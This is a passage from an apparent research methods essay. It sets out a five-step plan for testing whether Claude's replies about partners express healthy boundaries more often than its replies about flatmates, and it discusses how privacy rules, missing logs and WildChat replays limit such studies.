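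1. Find the association. In the exploration half, 26% of first replies about partners express healthy boundaries, compared with 14% of those about flatmates, a difference of 12 points. If the difference were close to zero or negative, the claim that the two go together in the logs would be false. A confounder could still be hiding a real effect, so this result alone wouldn't refute the causal claim, but it would remove the original reason for believing it.

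2. Adjust it. The researchers compare requests that are alike in the kind of complaint, length, apparent distress and language, using only the first message so that Claude's replies can't affect the controls. The difference falls to 8 points. If it fell below three with a narrow confidence interval, the association would mostly reflect what else people write when they ask about partners, and the logs would no longer support the causal claim.

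3. Edit real prompts. The researchers sample 1,000 first messages from the exploration half, one per user. They change partners to flatmates and flatmates to partners, use several wordings for each, and compare the results with unedited replays and a paraphrase baseline. The average effect is 7 points. With ten runs of each version and effects that vary between prompts by about 15 points, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±1.5 points. An interval entirely below three would refute the claim for these prompts. An interval from −2 to 9 would settle nothing.

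4. Weight by traffic. The sample deliberately included extra messages about rare kinds of complaint, so the researchers now give each kind its real share. The effect falls to 6 points. If it fell clearly below three, the claim about average use would be false, even though the relationship might matter a great deal in some conversations.

5. Confirm on the held-out half. The researchers write down their predictions, then repeat the adjusted comparison and the edited replays on new users without changing the method. If the weighted effect of the edits were clearly below three points this time, the claim would fail. Repeating only the comparison of logs wouldn't be enough, because both halves contain the same confounders.

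Some messages will be impossible to edit sensibly in the third step. For example, a question about whether to marry a partner would not make sense if it were about a flatmate. If this applied to 15% of the messages, the researchers should say that their claim covers only the other 85%. They should also have someone who doesn't know which messages were edited judge whether the edited ones sound natural.

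The adjusted difference in the logs (8 points) and the weighted effect of the edits (6 points) needn't match exactly. The extra two points might come from something the controls missed, such as a style of writing that is more common among people who ask about partners. A larger gap would need an explanation. If the edits had no effect, the most likely reason for the 8-point difference in the logs would be an unrecorded confounder, but the edits might also have removed something that is normally part of writing about a partner, such as affection for the person. Restoring the affection in some of the edited prompts would help to show which explanation is right.

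### What privacy rules and missing logs prevent

A company could run all five steps on its own logs, but its privacy rules would limit what it could check. Under the rules for Huang and colleagues' study, one language model would have to edit the prompts and another judge whether the edits were natural, with nobody reading the results. The researchers could test both models on public conversations first, but couldn't be sure the models would work as well on private ones.

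Privacy rules also limit which conversations researchers can study. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Someone writing about an abusive partner may well choose a temporary chat, so the traffic weights for relationship advice could be wrong, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the remaining data. Software also removed identifying information before the analysis. This matters little for an experiment that changes "partner" to "flatmate", but it could remove the names or places that another experiment needs to change.

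Outside researchers rarely have recent logs, but they can replay public collections. Williams and colleagues tested this approach by running three GPT-5 models on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is a usable but rough substitute for recent logs, at least for OpenAI's models, though nobody has shown that it works equally well for expressed values.

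Outsiders could do much of the third step by editing WildChat messages and running them on a current Claude model. They could take the traffic shares for the fourth step from statistics that companies publish, if the categories are fine enough to separate privacy from housework. They can't do the first, second or fifth steps for Claude without Anthropic's help. Outsiders could register the whole plan, including the edits and the labelling prompt, and Anthropic could run it on private conversations and return only totals. Anthropic already supplies aggregate statistics to outside groups, but this plan would also require it to run Claude on edited versions of its users' messages.
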